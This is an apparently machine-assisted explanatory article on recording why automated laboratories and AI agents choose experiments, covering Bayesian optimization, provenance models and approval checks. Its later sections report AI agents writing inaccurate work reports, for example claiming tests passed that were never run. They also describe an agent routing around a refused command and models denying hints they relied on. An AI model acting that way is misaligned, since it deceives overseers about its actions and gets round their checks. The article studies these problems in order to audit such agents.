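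The resulting record was a tree with ten levels. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) counts 9,312 research units in it, from whole investigations down to individual replicates. A reader could start with one growth measurement and follow the tree up to the nutrient test, the gene, the enzyme and the aim of the investigation.

A well-documented reason can still be wrong. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12, but it reached an incorrect conclusion about the gene YIL033C. The growth results fitted Adam's hypothesis that the gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase. However, the gene helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same results, and Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation. Anyone with the model can see that Adam could not have considered this explanation.

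*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve, the next robot scientist, searched for drugs. Eve first tested a random selection of compounds, then chose others in batches of 64, favouring those with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. The reason for testing a compound was therefore usually a calculation, though for the first compounds it was only random selection. Reproducing the calculation requires the model as it stood when Eve chose the batch, as well as the database of measurements.

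Chemists built ESCALATE, a software system for planning and recording experiments, to work with people as well as robots. *Experiment Specification, Capture and Laboratory Automation Technology (ESCALATE)* (Pendleton, Cattabriga and colleagues, 2019) divides each experiment into three parts: a template that sets the limits, a "model" that contains the intended experiment, and an "object" that describes what the laboratory did. In the final data, ESCALATE labels planned values "nominal" and measured ones "actual". It captured 4,336 attempts to grow perovskite crystals in ten months, including the failures.

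Several research groups used their own algorithms to choose experiments for ESCALATE. They received the earlier results and a file listing the feasible experiments, and sent back a list of row numbers. The two lists recorded the options and the choices, but the scores used to choose stayed with the outside groups. If a group lost its model, the laboratory would still know which experiments the group had requested but not why.

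### The cost of recording choices

Recording every choice in this detail could take more effort than it is worth. Storage is probably the smaller problem. Adam's entire tree took several hundred megabytes. ESCALATE's list of feasible experiments for one chemical system was about 200 megabytes, so saving a copy for each of 48 choices would take nearly 10 gigabytes. But the software could generate the list in about 15 seconds, so a laboratory could save only the limits and the program version, and regenerate the list when needed. This would work less well with many more variables, because the list quickly becomes too large to generate.

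It is harder to reduce the time people spend keeping records. King and colleagues describe most reporting standards as a compromise between what scientists should ideally record and what they can reasonably be expected to record. Robot scientists avoid much of this problem because the software already has the information when it makes a choice. Even so, King and colleagues wanted Adam's record to contain only the essential information, in a form that programs could use, rather than every robot movement.

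Kalinin and colleagues similarly say that human operators should explain consequential choices, such as introducing a new measurement program, modifying a sample or stopping an experiment. They consider it neither practical nor desirable to require an explanation for every turn of a knob. In one session, 671 recorded events came from 215 cycles of measuring, intervening and measuring again, all under the same policy. One full record of the policy could cover the whole session, with a short entry for each event.

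Experiment 17 could work the same way. If the scientist has told the AI agent to accept any proposal within certain limits, the record of the acceptance needs only a reference to that rule and the result of the check. The laboratory would need a fuller record if the agent changed the proposal, rejected it or asked for wider limits. The optimizer's evidence and scores change every time, so its part of the record cannot shrink as much, but a program can save them automatically.

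Deciding what counts as routine is difficult because people may not notice that a choice is unusual until much later. Software can detect some departures by comparing the proposal with the instructions, or by checking whether an operator is retaking an image with new settings. It could then prompt the operator to choose a reason from a short menu, such as "blurred" or "planned comparison". Kalinin and colleagues' manual sessions averaged about twelve retries each, so this would add about a dozen clicks per session, though busy operators might still choose the first option every time.

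Detailed records can also save work later. Brunnsåker and colleagues keep all their hypotheses and results in a database, including refuted hypotheses, along with every query to a language model and its response. When their system generated the hypothesis that extra proline would make yeast less resistant to formic acid, they found that an earlier experiment had already used proline as a control. The data showed no such effect, so testing the hypothesis in a new experiment became a low priority. King and colleagues also reused Adam's data, including preparatory measurements that its original conclusions had not relied on, and found that removing non-essential enzymes generally made yeast grow faster. They accept that formal records require extra resources but argue that reusing knowledge is generally cheaper than repeating experiments. They also say that their example does not prove the approach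 would be worthwhile elsewhere.

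## Decisions made by Bayesian optimization and active learning

The optimizer's part in choosing Experiment 17 is easier to explain than the AI agent's because it was a calculation. Anyone with the same inputs can repeat it and should get 50 µL at 80 °C again. But the inputs include about a dozen settings and temporary values besides the sixteen earlier results, and a small change in some of them would have changed the reaction sent to the robot.

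### Predicting an untried reaction

Bayesian optimization usually relies on a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to possible curves relating reaction conditions to yield. For any untried reaction, it gives a mean *μ*, the predicted yield, and a standard deviation *σ*, the uncertainty of that prediction.

The model has two main ingredients. The prior mean is the yield it assumes where it has no data. The kernel is a formula for how closely the yields of two reactions should be related. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, give a common kernel for a single variable such as temperature:

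*k*(*x*, *x′*) = *s*² exp(−(*x* − *x′*)² / 2*l*²)

Here *s* is the typical variation in yield, and *l* is the length scale, the distance over which conditions count as similar. With a short length scale for temperature, a result at 70 °C has little effect on the prediction for 80 °C. Dividing *k* by *s*² gives the correlation between the two yields.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that measurements have no noise and only one earlier result, the 60%, affects the prediction for 50 µL at 80 °C. If the prior mean is 55%, *s* is 10 percentage points and the correlation is 0.6, then

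*μ* = 55 + 0.6 × (60 − 55) = 58

*σ* = 10 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 8

The earlier result raises the prediction from 55% to 58% and reduces the uncertainty from 10 points to 8. With more results, the calculation uses matrices to weigh them against one another.

Software normally sets *s* and *l* to the values that make the observed yields most probable. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that a small dataset may not determine these values well, so the model can be overconfident or too uncertain. Real models also include a noise variance. If it is zero, the predicted curve passes through every measurement, and the model treats small differences between repeated runs as real effects.

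### Why B beat A

An acquisition function turns each mean and standard deviation into a score, and the optimizer proposes the reaction with the highest score. One of the most widely used is expected improvement, the average amount by which a reaction should beat the best yield so far, counting any result below the best as zero:

EI = (*μ* − *y*<sub>best</sub>) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *y*<sub>best</sub>) / *σ*

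Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. Some versions subtract a margin from *μ* − *y*<sub>best</sub>, so that tiny improvements don't count.

Before Experiment 17, the best yield was 60% and two candidates stood out. Candidate A was close to conditions that had already worked well, and its predicted yield had a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Candidate B was 50 µL at 80 °C, with a predicted mean of 58% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

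- A: *z* = 1, so EI = 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.17
- B: *z* = −0.25, so EI = −2 × 0.401 + 8 × 0.387 = 2.29

The optimizer proposed B, even though the model predicted that it would fall short of the 60% record, because B could have beaten the record by much more than A. B had a 40% chance of beating it, compared with 84% for A, but any improvement from A would probably have been small.

A slightly different fit could have given A a higher score than B. If the software had estimated *s* as 9.375 instead of 10, B's standard deviation would have been 7.5 and its score 2.10. A's standard deviation would have shrunk in proportion, but its score would still have been higher, at 2.14.

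Other acquisition functions can lead to a different choice from the same predictions. Probability of improvement doesn't account for the size of the gain, so A would score higher. The upper confidence bound is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so A would score higher if the multiple were less than two-thirds, and B if it were more.

Someone who had only the sixteen results and the chosen point would not know about A or how close the scores were.

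### What to store

Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend that published studies report the model, the noise assumptions, the acquisition function, the random seeds and the software versions, among other things. Recomputing a single choice also requires the values in effect when it was made.

| What to store | Why the choice depends on it |
|---|---|
| Exact data snapshot | If someone had entered the best yield as 59%, A would have won by 3.06 to 2.72, even with the same predictions |
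| Exclusions | Leaving out a suspect run changes the predictions near it |
| Scaling | It determines how many microlitres count as the same distance as one degree |
| Kernel, prior mean, noise and fitted parameters | They determine every mean and standard deviation |
| Acquisition function and settings | Probability of improvement would have chosen A |
| Candidate set | A list of volumes in steps of 20 µL would not include 50 µL |
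| Constraints | In some methods, a 10% chance that B would fail cuts its score to 2.06 |
| Random seeds | The search for the highest score often starts at random points |
| Optimizer restarts | A search with too few starting points might find A and miss B |
| Tie-breaking | If scores are equal, the order of the candidate list may decide |
| Software versions | An update can change a default setting or the random numbers that a seed produces |
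| Pending experiments | The optimizer may avoid conditions that the robot is already testing |
| Human overrides | A recomputation gives the optimizer's proposal, which a person may have replaced |

Failed runs make the data snapshot harder to reconstruct. One method that Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe assigns a failed experiment the worst valid result so far, which discourages the optimizer from trying similar conditions. If the worst yield so far is 12% and a later reaction yields 5%, the failed experiment's value also drops to 5%. An auditor who used 5% to reconstruct a decision made before that later reaction would include data that was not yet available. A reaction that made no product is evidence about its conditions, but a crashed analyser is not, so each exclusion needs its own explanation.

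The model can contain random numbers as well. To avoid getting stuck near a mediocre optimum, researchers growing strontium titanate films drew a new prior mean before each choice, at random from between the lowest and highest results so far. If the same method had drawn a prior mean of 50 instead of 55 for Experiment 17, B's predicted mean would have been 56 and its score 1.58. A's prediction depended mainly on nearby results rather than the prior mean, so A would probably have been chosen.

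Software can also choose the kernel and acquisition function, as *BOOST* (2025) proposes. The record then needs to include the pair used for each experiment, since the campaign's initial settings may no longer apply. *BOOST* also reports the limits placed on the fitted noise, length scale and overall variation. If a fitted value equals its limit, the limit probably determined it more than the data did.

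Finding the highest score requires a search because the score can have several peaks. BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimization, begins by sampling random points and then improves the promising ones. Its settings include the number of samples, the number of restarts and an optional time limit. With a time limit, a slower computer could stop earlier in the search and return a different reaction. Ties are most likely early in a campaign, when large areas have no data and the model gives every reaction there nearly the same mean and uncertainty.

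A laboratory can either save each fitted model or save what it needs to rebuild the model. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a computational project that takes the second approach. At each iteration, the software commits its training script, list of variables and metrics to a version history, even if the attempt crashes or the software discards it. The team can rerun an old version to regenerate the model and compare the files byte for byte.

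Most laboratories do not need an exact match. In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, all 216 saved models reproduced their recorded results within set numerical tolerances. B beat A by 0.12, so a difference in the sixth decimal place would not matter, though it could reverse a near-tie. The microscopy team also changed results that the software was not supposed to have seen yet and confirmed that its ranking of the options stayed the same. This is a useful check on a data snapshot, because a recomputation can give the right answer while using results that were not available at the time.

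### Batches and late results

Many robots can run several experiments at once. Batch methods select these experiments based on both their scores and how much they overlap, because the highest-scoring reactions may be nearly identical. A reaction with a modest score may therefore be included because it differs from the others in the batch.

Experiments in the same batch can also be chosen for different reasons. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe Ada, a self-driving laboratory that spray-coated up to four samples at a time. Its software cycled through four selection rules. Three were upper confidence bounds with different settings, and the fourth spread samples across untested conditions. Each sample's record needs to identify the rule that selected it. In another laboratory, the software chose 48 battery electrolytes at a time using a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a random curve from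 the model and picks the curve's highest point. Explaining why the software chose a particular electrolyte requires the random draw or the seed that produced it.

In an asynchronous campaign, the optimizer chooses an experiment whenever a machine becomes free, even if other results are pending. Suppose it has to choose Experiment 18 while Experiment 17 is running. It has the same sixteen results as before, so without a rule for pending experiments it would probably propose 50 µL at 80 °C again.

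One solution is to give each running experiment a plausible invented result. A project searching for organic laser materials did this by sampling the results from its current model. For Experiment 17, the sample might be 66%, which would make similar reactions look attractive, or 50%, which would steer the optimizer elsewhere. The software discards the invented value when the real one arrives, so the laboratory needs to save the invented value with the choice it influenced. Otherwise, an auditor who recomputes the choice of Experiment 18 using the measured 62% may get a different reaction and wrongly conclude that the record is faulty.

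The simplest way to track which results the optimizer used for each choice is to store a list of them, with the version of each one. Experiment numbers and measurement times are not enough, because a slow analysis of Experiment 15 might finish after the optimizer has chosen Experiment 17, and someone might correct an earlier yield the next day.

A status such as "running" can also mislead. Meta's *Source code for ax.api.client* shows that Ax, the company's optimization software, changes the status to "running" as soon as it generates a proposal, even though the robot may not start for hours. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend separate labels for proposed, queued, running, completed, failed and cancelled experiments.

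### Choosing an experiment for information

In active learning, software chooses experiments mainly for the information their results will provide. Bayesian optimization also chooses experiments partly for information, but usually with the final aim of finding a better result. A laboratory might use active learning to map accurately how yield depends on temperature, including temperatures where yield is low.

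For a Gaussian process with measurement noise *σ*<sub>n</sub>, the information that one measurement provides about the true yield at those conditions is

*I* = ½ log₂(1 + *σ*² / *σ*<sub>n</sub>²)

If the noise is 2 percentage points, measuring A would provide 0.5 bits and measuring B about 2.0 bits. With a standard deviation of 7.5, B would still provide far more information than A, so the small change that reversed the expected-improvement choice would not reverse this one. The formula does not use the predicted yield.

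Luthra and colleagues mapped nanoparticle films with X-rays using gpCAM, a program that chooses measurements with a Gaussian process. In one experiment they used an upper confidence bound to find the strongest signal. They also used a rule that favoured uncertain positions where the predicted signal changed most steeply, which helped them locate the edge of a region. A weak signal would be disappointing under the first rule but could be useful under the second, so an auditor has to know which rule chose each position.

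*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) combines these aims in one score:

expected utility + *η* × information − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk

The weights *η*, *λ* and *κ* express how much the laboratory cares about each term. If utility is the predicted yield, and A and B have equal cost and risk, B scores higher only if *η* is more than about 2.6 percentage points per bit. The right value of *η* can't be found by experiment, because it depends on what the laboratory wants. The record should therefore show both the value and who set it.

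### When people overrule the optimizer

People often have information that the optimizer lacks, such as the fact that a bottle is nearly empty. They can reject a proposal, change it, add an experiment of their own or alter the rule for future choices. Each of these interventions can affect the rest of the campaign.

Meta's current client for Ax lets a user fix some conditions before requesting a proposal. If a scientist fixes the temperature at 80 °C, the optimizer chooses only the volume, but the resulting proposal of 50 µL at 80 °C looks the same as one in which it chose both values. The laboratory should therefore save the request with the proposal. Users can also add their own experiments, whose results inform the model like any others. Meta's *Source code for ax.core.generator_run*, from the older version 0.5.0, has a label for manual entries but no dedicated fields for who made them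 or why.

Rejecting a proposal is more complicated. Suppose the scientist turns down B because the catalyst has run out. If she marks it "abandoned", Ax will not suggest it again, even after a delivery. If she marks it "failed", Ax may suggest it again, but the record will contain a failure that never happened. The client accepts a written reason for a failed trial but not for an abandoned one, although a lower-level function in Ax 0.5.0 accepts a reason for abandonment. In that version, an abandoned trial still counts as pending, so a rejected proposal can influence later choices even though it never produced a result.

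Changes to the selection rule affect many experiments at once. During one X-ray session, Luthra and colleagues changed the noise model and went from one objective to two. While measuring another sample in the same session, they switched from expected improvement to an upper confidence bound. A single settings file saved at the end of the session would misdescribe the earlier choices. Their transcripts record the edits that the AI agents made with their editing tools, including the old text, new text, author and time. An auditor can use these to work out when a setting changed, provided nobody changed it another way.

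### What the tools save

Optimization software saves many of these details, but mostly so that a campaign can resume after an interruption. Explaining an old choice requires the state from before that choice, rather than the state after it that is used to resume the campaign.

Of the tools compared here, Ax keeps the most detailed record of a proposal. In version 0.5.0, the record can include the permitted conditions, the objective, the model's name and settings, the time taken, and the predicted mean and uncertainty for the proposed reaction. For Experiment 17, it would preserve B's predicted mean of 58 and uncertainty of 8, but not A's 62 and 2. Ax can also save the model's state after a proposal, but Meta's documentation says to use this only to continue the campaign, not to reproduce the conditions of the original choice.

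The random seed is easy to lose. In version 1.3.0 of Ax, the client's seed is optional, and without one the results may differ between runs. The client also omits the seed when it saves a campaign to a file, so a restored client starts without one even if the laboratory had set it. SpotOptim, another optimization program, is meant to give identical results from the same seed, but reproducing a run this way still requires a record of the seed.

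Some of Ax's rules can also change a proposal after the model has scored it. One option adjusts the highest-scoring reaction to match a reference recipe as closely as possible without a loss in performance. Version 0.5.0 can redraw a proposal up to five times to avoid repeating an earlier reaction, according to Meta's *Source code for ax.modelbridge.generation_strategy*. An auditor who recomputes only the highest score might therefore get a different reaction from the one Ax proposed.

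BayBE, an open-source tool for planning experiments, represents a whole campaign as one object, which BayBE's *Campaigns* describes as a way to both run and document an experimentation process. The object can be saved as JSON and restored. BayBE's *Serialization* says that the restored copy behaves identically, although the file may omit temporary data and cached calculations, which the software recreates when needed. One of BayBE's examples restores a campaign and compares the recommendations from the original and the restored copy. A laboratory could test its own records the same way, but it would need to save a copy before every choice and record the BayBE version, because a configuration file can leave out any setting that has a default value.

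| Tool | What it can save | What the laboratory should add |
|---|---|---|
| Ax | Results, settings, and the prediction for each proposal | The client's seed, the losing candidates and the state before each choice |
| BayBE | The whole campaign | A copy before each choice, and the software version |
| BoTorch | Nothing automatically; it returns the proposal and its score | Almost everything |

BoTorch leaves storage to the calling program. By default, its search returns only the best point, but a setting makes it return the result of every restart. If one restart had ended at the runner-up, A, that setting would have preserved it.

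The completeness of the record depends on how often the software saves, as well as what it saves. By default, optimas, a program that can run Ax, saves the model after every five results. The last copy before Experiment 17 would contain fifteen results, although the optimizer used sixteen to choose that experiment. Ax's current client saves to a database automatically only if the user sets one up. An older Ax interface has an option to log storage errors and continue. This could keep an overnight campaign running, but it might leave a gap in the record that nobody notices until an audit.

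### Recomputing a choice and judging it

If an auditor recomputes the choice of Experiment 17 and gets B, they have shown that the stored data, model and rule lead to B. The model could still be badly wrong. A mislabelled vial among the first sixteen experiments would distort the original calculation and the repeat in the same way, so the two would agree.

The outcome does not show whether B was a good choice either. B had a 60% chance of falling short of the record, so a yield of 55% would not have made it a bad choice. The actual yield of 62% is not evidence in its favor, because the robot did not run B as proposed.

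A series of choices provides better evidence than a single one. If the model's uncertainties are realistic, about two-thirds of the results, or about twenty out of thirty, should fall within one standard deviation of their predictions. If only ten do, the model is probably overconfident, and its expected-improvement scores are unreliable. This test needs the predictions the software saved before each experiment, because a model fitted afterwards has already been fitted to the results.

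A realistic model may still be paired with a poor rule for choosing experiments. Kalinin and colleagues suggest using complete records to estimate what would have happened if the software had chosen differently. The difference in outcome between the chosen option and the best alternative is called regret. If the software chose B, and a simulation estimated yields of 63% for A and 59% for B, the estimated regret would be 4 percentage points. But a simulation built from the same sixteen results may have the same errors as the optimizer. Running A in the laboratory would give better evidence about that one reaction but would require another experiment. To judge the rule itself, the laboratory would have to compare whole campaigns that started from the same data, which is much less expensive with a simulated reaction than with real chemicals.

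## Decisions made by language-model agents

An auditor can recompute the optimizer's proposal of 50 µL at 80 °C from stored numbers. The AI agent's decision to accept that proposal is harder to reconstruct, because a language model produced the decision from a large body of text, some of which the laboratory may be unable to read.

### What shapes an AI agent's choice

Each time an AI agent has to act, its software gathers instructions, earlier messages and other material into a single input, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model replies with text or a request to call a tool. A record of a decision therefore needs the context as the model received it, plus the settings and permissions in force at the time.

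| What shapes the choice | What to store for Experiment 17 | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The name the software requested and the name the provider returned | The provider changes the model behind a name |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The full text | The log has only the file's location |
| Conversation | Every message before the acceptance | The provider stores the history, and the laboratory's software sends only the newest message |
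| Retrieved documents | The passages the agent read, such as a note on the catalyst | The log has a link, and the page changes |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The notes the software inserted, and how it selected them | A later note overwrites an earlier one |
| Summary of older context | The summary, and the text it replaced | The provider encrypts the summary |
| Tool definitions | The descriptions of the optimizer and robot that the model received | A software update changes them |
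| Tool results | The optimizer's whole reply | The log has a shortened version |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness and output limits | The software relies on defaults, which differ between models |
| Approvals | The scientist's limits, and when she set them | Someone changes a limit outside the approval step |

TRACE, a research tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), automatically saves the complete context and the request to the provider before each model call. It also records how the software selected, inserted and changed each memory. Other logs contain far less. Some in *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from AI agents on GitHub, give the location and size of the prompt file but not its text. If somebody has edited the file since, a reader cannot recover the agent's instructions from the log alone.

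Approvals belong in the table because they can affect what an agent chooses as well as what it may do. Liu and colleagues ran simulated campaigns on stored measurements with different injection limits. With a limit of 28, enough for every well, their AI agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st injection. With tighter limits, it typically reached that well around its seventh. They ran the 28-injection campaign only once, so the pattern needs confirmation. Still, an auditor who did not know the limit could easily misread the agent's strategy.

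### What a hosted provider may hide

A laboratory that runs its own model can save everything in the table. If a company hosts the model, the company controls some of that information.

A provider can change the model behind a name, so TRACE stores both the name it requested and the name the provider reported. The reported name is better evidence of which model version ran, but it still depends on the provider's labelling.

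Providers can also hide the summary of older context. When a conversation grows too long, software can replace the older parts with something shorter, which is called compaction. OpenAI returns the replacement as an encrypted item that customers cannot read, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar item. According to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, user messages stay word for word, and the encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The item can also contain definitions of tools that a developer added during the conversation.

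Suppose the AI agent read a warning during Experiment 3 that the catalyst decomposes when hot, and its earlier messages were compacted into a summary after Experiment 12. The laboratory can keep its own copy of the original messages, though it has to do so deliberately because OpenAI suggests dropping them from later requests to save time. But the copy shows only the text that was summarized, so nobody at the laboratory could tell whether the summary still contained the warning when the agent accepted 80 °C.

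The model's reasoning may be hidden too. Many models write out intermediate steps before replying. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers can see the length of this text but not the text itself. In one of its examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens (small pieces of text) in the model's output were hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reply includes a summary of the reasoning only if the laboratory requests one when it makes the call. Anthropic also shows a summary at most, and returns the full reasoning in encrypted form.

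### PROV-AGENT, class by class

A folder of prompts and replies does not show which reaction they led to. Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT to put the prompts and replies in the same graph as the rest of the experiment. Each PROV-AGENT class is a kind of PROV activity, entity or agent.

| Class | Kind in PROV | What it represents | In Experiment 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Campaign` | Activity | The whole campaign | The attempt to raise the yield |
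| `Workflow` | Activity | A group of connected tasks | One round of the loop |
| `Task` | Activity | An ordinary step | `propose17`, `run17`, `measure17` |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One use of a tool by an AI agent | `accept17` |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to a model | `call17` |
| `AIAgent` | Agent | The AI agent | `ai_agent` |
| `AIModel` | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings | `model17` |
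| `Prompt` | Entity | The input to the call | `prompt17` |
| `ResponseData` | Entity | The model's reply | `response17` |
| `DomainData` | Entity | Scientific data and parameters | `results16`, `proposal17`, `order17`, `readings17`, `yield17` |
| `SchedulingData` | Entity | Where a task ran | The computer that ran the optimizer |
| `TelemetryData` | Entity | Use of processors and disks | That computer's workload |

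The vial is not data, so it remains an ordinary PROV entity. The acceptance now has two activities, one for the model call and one for the tool that used the reply. The prefix `pa:` marks PROV-AGENT's classes:

```
activity(call17, [prov:type='pa:AIModelInvocation'])
used(call17, prompt17, -)
used(call17, model17, -)
wasGeneratedBy(response17, call17, -)
wasAttributedTo(response17, ai_agent)

activity(accept17, [prov:type='pa:AgentTool'])
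wasAssociatedWith(accept17, ai_agent, -)
wasInformedBy(accept17, call17)
used(accept17, proposal17, -)
wasGeneratedBy(order17, accept17, -)
wasAttributedTo(order17, ai_agent)
```

Recording the optimizer's calculation as a `Task` avoids crediting the AI agent with the optimizer's proposal. The calculation could also be an `AgentTool`, since the agent requested it, but PROV-AGENT attributes whatever an agent's tools generate to the agent. Alnasir points out that PROV-AGENT is mainly for models that work with prompts and replies. An optimizer has neither, so the laboratory has to define its own fields for the kernel and the scores.

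Souza and colleagues give five example queries, which would work like this for Experiment 17:

1. To find the data behind the decision, a program goes back from `order17` through `accept17` to `proposal17` and then to `results16`.
2. To find the options and the reasoning, it collects the inputs to `accept17` and the text of `response17`.
3. To investigate a surprising decision, it follows `wasInformedBy` to `call17` and retrieves the prompt and the reply.
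4. To see what the decision influenced, it goes forward from `order17` to the run, the yield and any later proposal that used the result.
5. To trace an error, it searches backwards for the source and forwards for everything the error may have affected.

The second query can return only the options that reached the AI agent. If the optimizer sent the agent only its best candidate, B, and not the runner-up, A, the graph of the agent's decision will not contain A. The "reasoning" is only the text of the model's reply, which may not be what drove the choice.

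To collect the records with Flowcept, which is open-source software, a developer adds a one-line marker to each tool in the agent's program and sends model calls through a wrapper. The wrapper saves the prompt, the reply, and the model's name, provider and settings. Flowcept then connects these records to the other tasks.

The evidence for PROV-AGENT is preliminary. Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent compares scored control options for each layer. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so they illustrated the queries with a workflow that imitated the planned one. They did not measure how often the queries returned complete answers.

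The paper's implementation also stored only an identifier and a name for the AI agent, although PROV-AGENT allows other details, such as the versions of the agent's tools. If the laboratory changed those tools halfway through the campaign, `ai_agent` would look the same before and after. The paper describes no class for an approval either, so the laboratory would have to add one.

### Records the agent writes and records it does not

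An AI agent's own report is the easiest record of its work to obtain. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions.

Some of that gap is harmless, since a report as long as the log would be useless. The errors are more worrying. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. When agents departed from their plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plans more than what the agents had done. In Experiment 17, the equivalent would be a report that the robot ran the reaction at 50 µL and 80 °C.

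The study covered only programming and does not show how often such reports are false. A language model judged many of the claims, but its verdicts agreed poorly with a human check and were too lenient, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from them. Laboratory agents can also write accurate notes. Penkov and Shen found this when they spot-checked numbers in APS ELN, but they needed the original files to do so.

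A laboratory can use permissions to protect those files. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an AI agent recorded its coating runs under its own notebook account, while a person attached every measurement used to score the agent. The agent could describe its work freely but could not alter or select the measurements.

Records made inside the agent's program, such as Flowcept's, do not rely on the agent's own description of what it did. Flowcept's wrapper saves the prompt that the program sent, even if the agent later describes it differently. This works only where a developer has installed the wrapper, and a tool that the developer has not marked for recording may leave no entry.

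Brueckner and colleagues built K-Dense BYOK, an application that logs each action its agent takes. Each log entry includes the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the action read or wrote, with a hash of their contents. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. It writes a separate notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions, so a reader can compare the agent's account with the logged actions.

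The application labels each link between an action and a file:

| Label | When it applies | Example from Experiment 17 |
|---|---|---|
| "Observed" | The tool named the file, or the folder changed during a command and no other step could explain the change | The agent saves `order17.json` with its file-writing tool |
| "Inferred" | A neighbouring step could also explain the change | Two scripts finish close together and a new file appears |
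| "Declared" | The only evidence is the model's statement | The agent states that it used the catalyst note |

A "declared" link never becomes "observed". *From Agent Traces to Trust* uses similar labels, but its "inferred" label means that a person or model judged the link afterwards. A laboratory that combines records from different tools will need to define the labels itself.

Even an observed record has gaps. K-Dense BYOK's log omits software versions and random seeds, shortens long tool inputs, and can miss changes made by a very quick command. If a specialist agent passes on some of the work the agent gave it, the log does not record that second handover. The log is an ordinary file in the project folder, where the agent can run commands with the researcher's permissions. The agent may therefore be able to alter the log even without a tool for writing to it, so the laboratory would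 also need a way to detect alterations.

Everyone who wrote the report on K-Dense BYOK works for the company that makes it. They compared it with two competitors and found that it did best. They scored the files each system delivered rather than the log, so the comparison provides no evidence that the labels are accurate.

### How approvals and checks enter the record

Even a perfect log of an AI agent's actions might not show whether anyone had authorized them. A system that Liu and colleagues described in November 2026 records authorizations for a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and measures the masses of its components.

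The AI agent first drafts limits for the campaign. The researcher sees them on an approval card, which lists the objective, the wells the agent may measure, the method and the maximum number of injections. Approving the card changes the stored plan from "draft" to "approved". A separate switch controls whether the agent may act on its own. Within the approved limits, the agent can then choose measurements without asking again, but software checks each request in four stages:

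1. The agent's program checks the tool's inputs, the emergency stop, the switch, the campaign's limits and the method.
2. The laboratory's server confirms that the sample exists and creates a measurement record marked "submitted".
3. A service on the instrument's computer checks the method again, the queue, and whether another session is using the instrument.
4. The software then checks the instrument's status in case the run failed to start.

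The system stores each tool call with its inputs and result, including the error message if the request fails a check. An auditor can trace a data file to the request that produced it and compare that request with the approved limits. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells. The earlier approval and the automatic checks are the main evidence that those wells were authorized.

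The stored errors also show that the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. The agent's program stopped nine of them: three repeated calls, three requests for wells already in the queue, two attempts to create a campaign that already existed, and one injection before the researcher had turned on the switch. The instrument's service stopped the other three, two because another session had the instrument and one because the queue was full.

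The limit that someone raised outside the approval step was the most serious gap in this record, but there were others. Twelve injections took place outside the campaign and did not count towards its limit, so the campaign's total of 20 understates how much the instrument was used. Clearing the chat also clears the agent's reasoning log, although the campaign's results and actions are kept elsewhere. The team lists a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work.

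Suppose the scientist in Experiment 17 approved only a temperature range that included 80 °C. The record should show that she approved the range, not 80 °C individually. If the reaction later proved unsafe, an investigator would need to know whether she had seen that temperature or only the range.

A request can pass the checks and still be wrong. If the agent had miscopied 80 °C as 60 °C, the value might still have been within the limits. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that when a wrong but valid value reached a tool, two-thirds of the tasks the agent would otherwise have solved ended with a wrong result, and agents rarely repeated the call with the right value. The paper recommends comparing the values in a call with the original request. For Experiment 17, that means comparing `order17` with `proposal17` before the robot starts.

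The record should also show what an agent did after a refusal. In one run in *GH-AWTrace*, an agent was denied permission to use a command, said it would try a different approach, and then reported that it had published its summary. The second approach may have been acceptable, but a reviewer who saw only the successful result would have no reason to check.

### Whether a stated reason explains the choice

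An AI agent might write, just before accepting a proposal, that it is doing so because nobody has tested conditions near 80 °C. There is a reasonable argument for treating this as the explanation, since the model wrote the reason first and the text was then part of its input when it produced the decision. Writing out intermediate steps can also greatly improve a model's answers to difficult questions, which suggests that the steps sometimes affect the answer.

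Researchers have tested this argument by planting a cue in a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments in which the cue was a pattern in the positions of the answers, or a suggestion that an authority favoured one of them. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, summarized in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which models denied seeing hints they had used.

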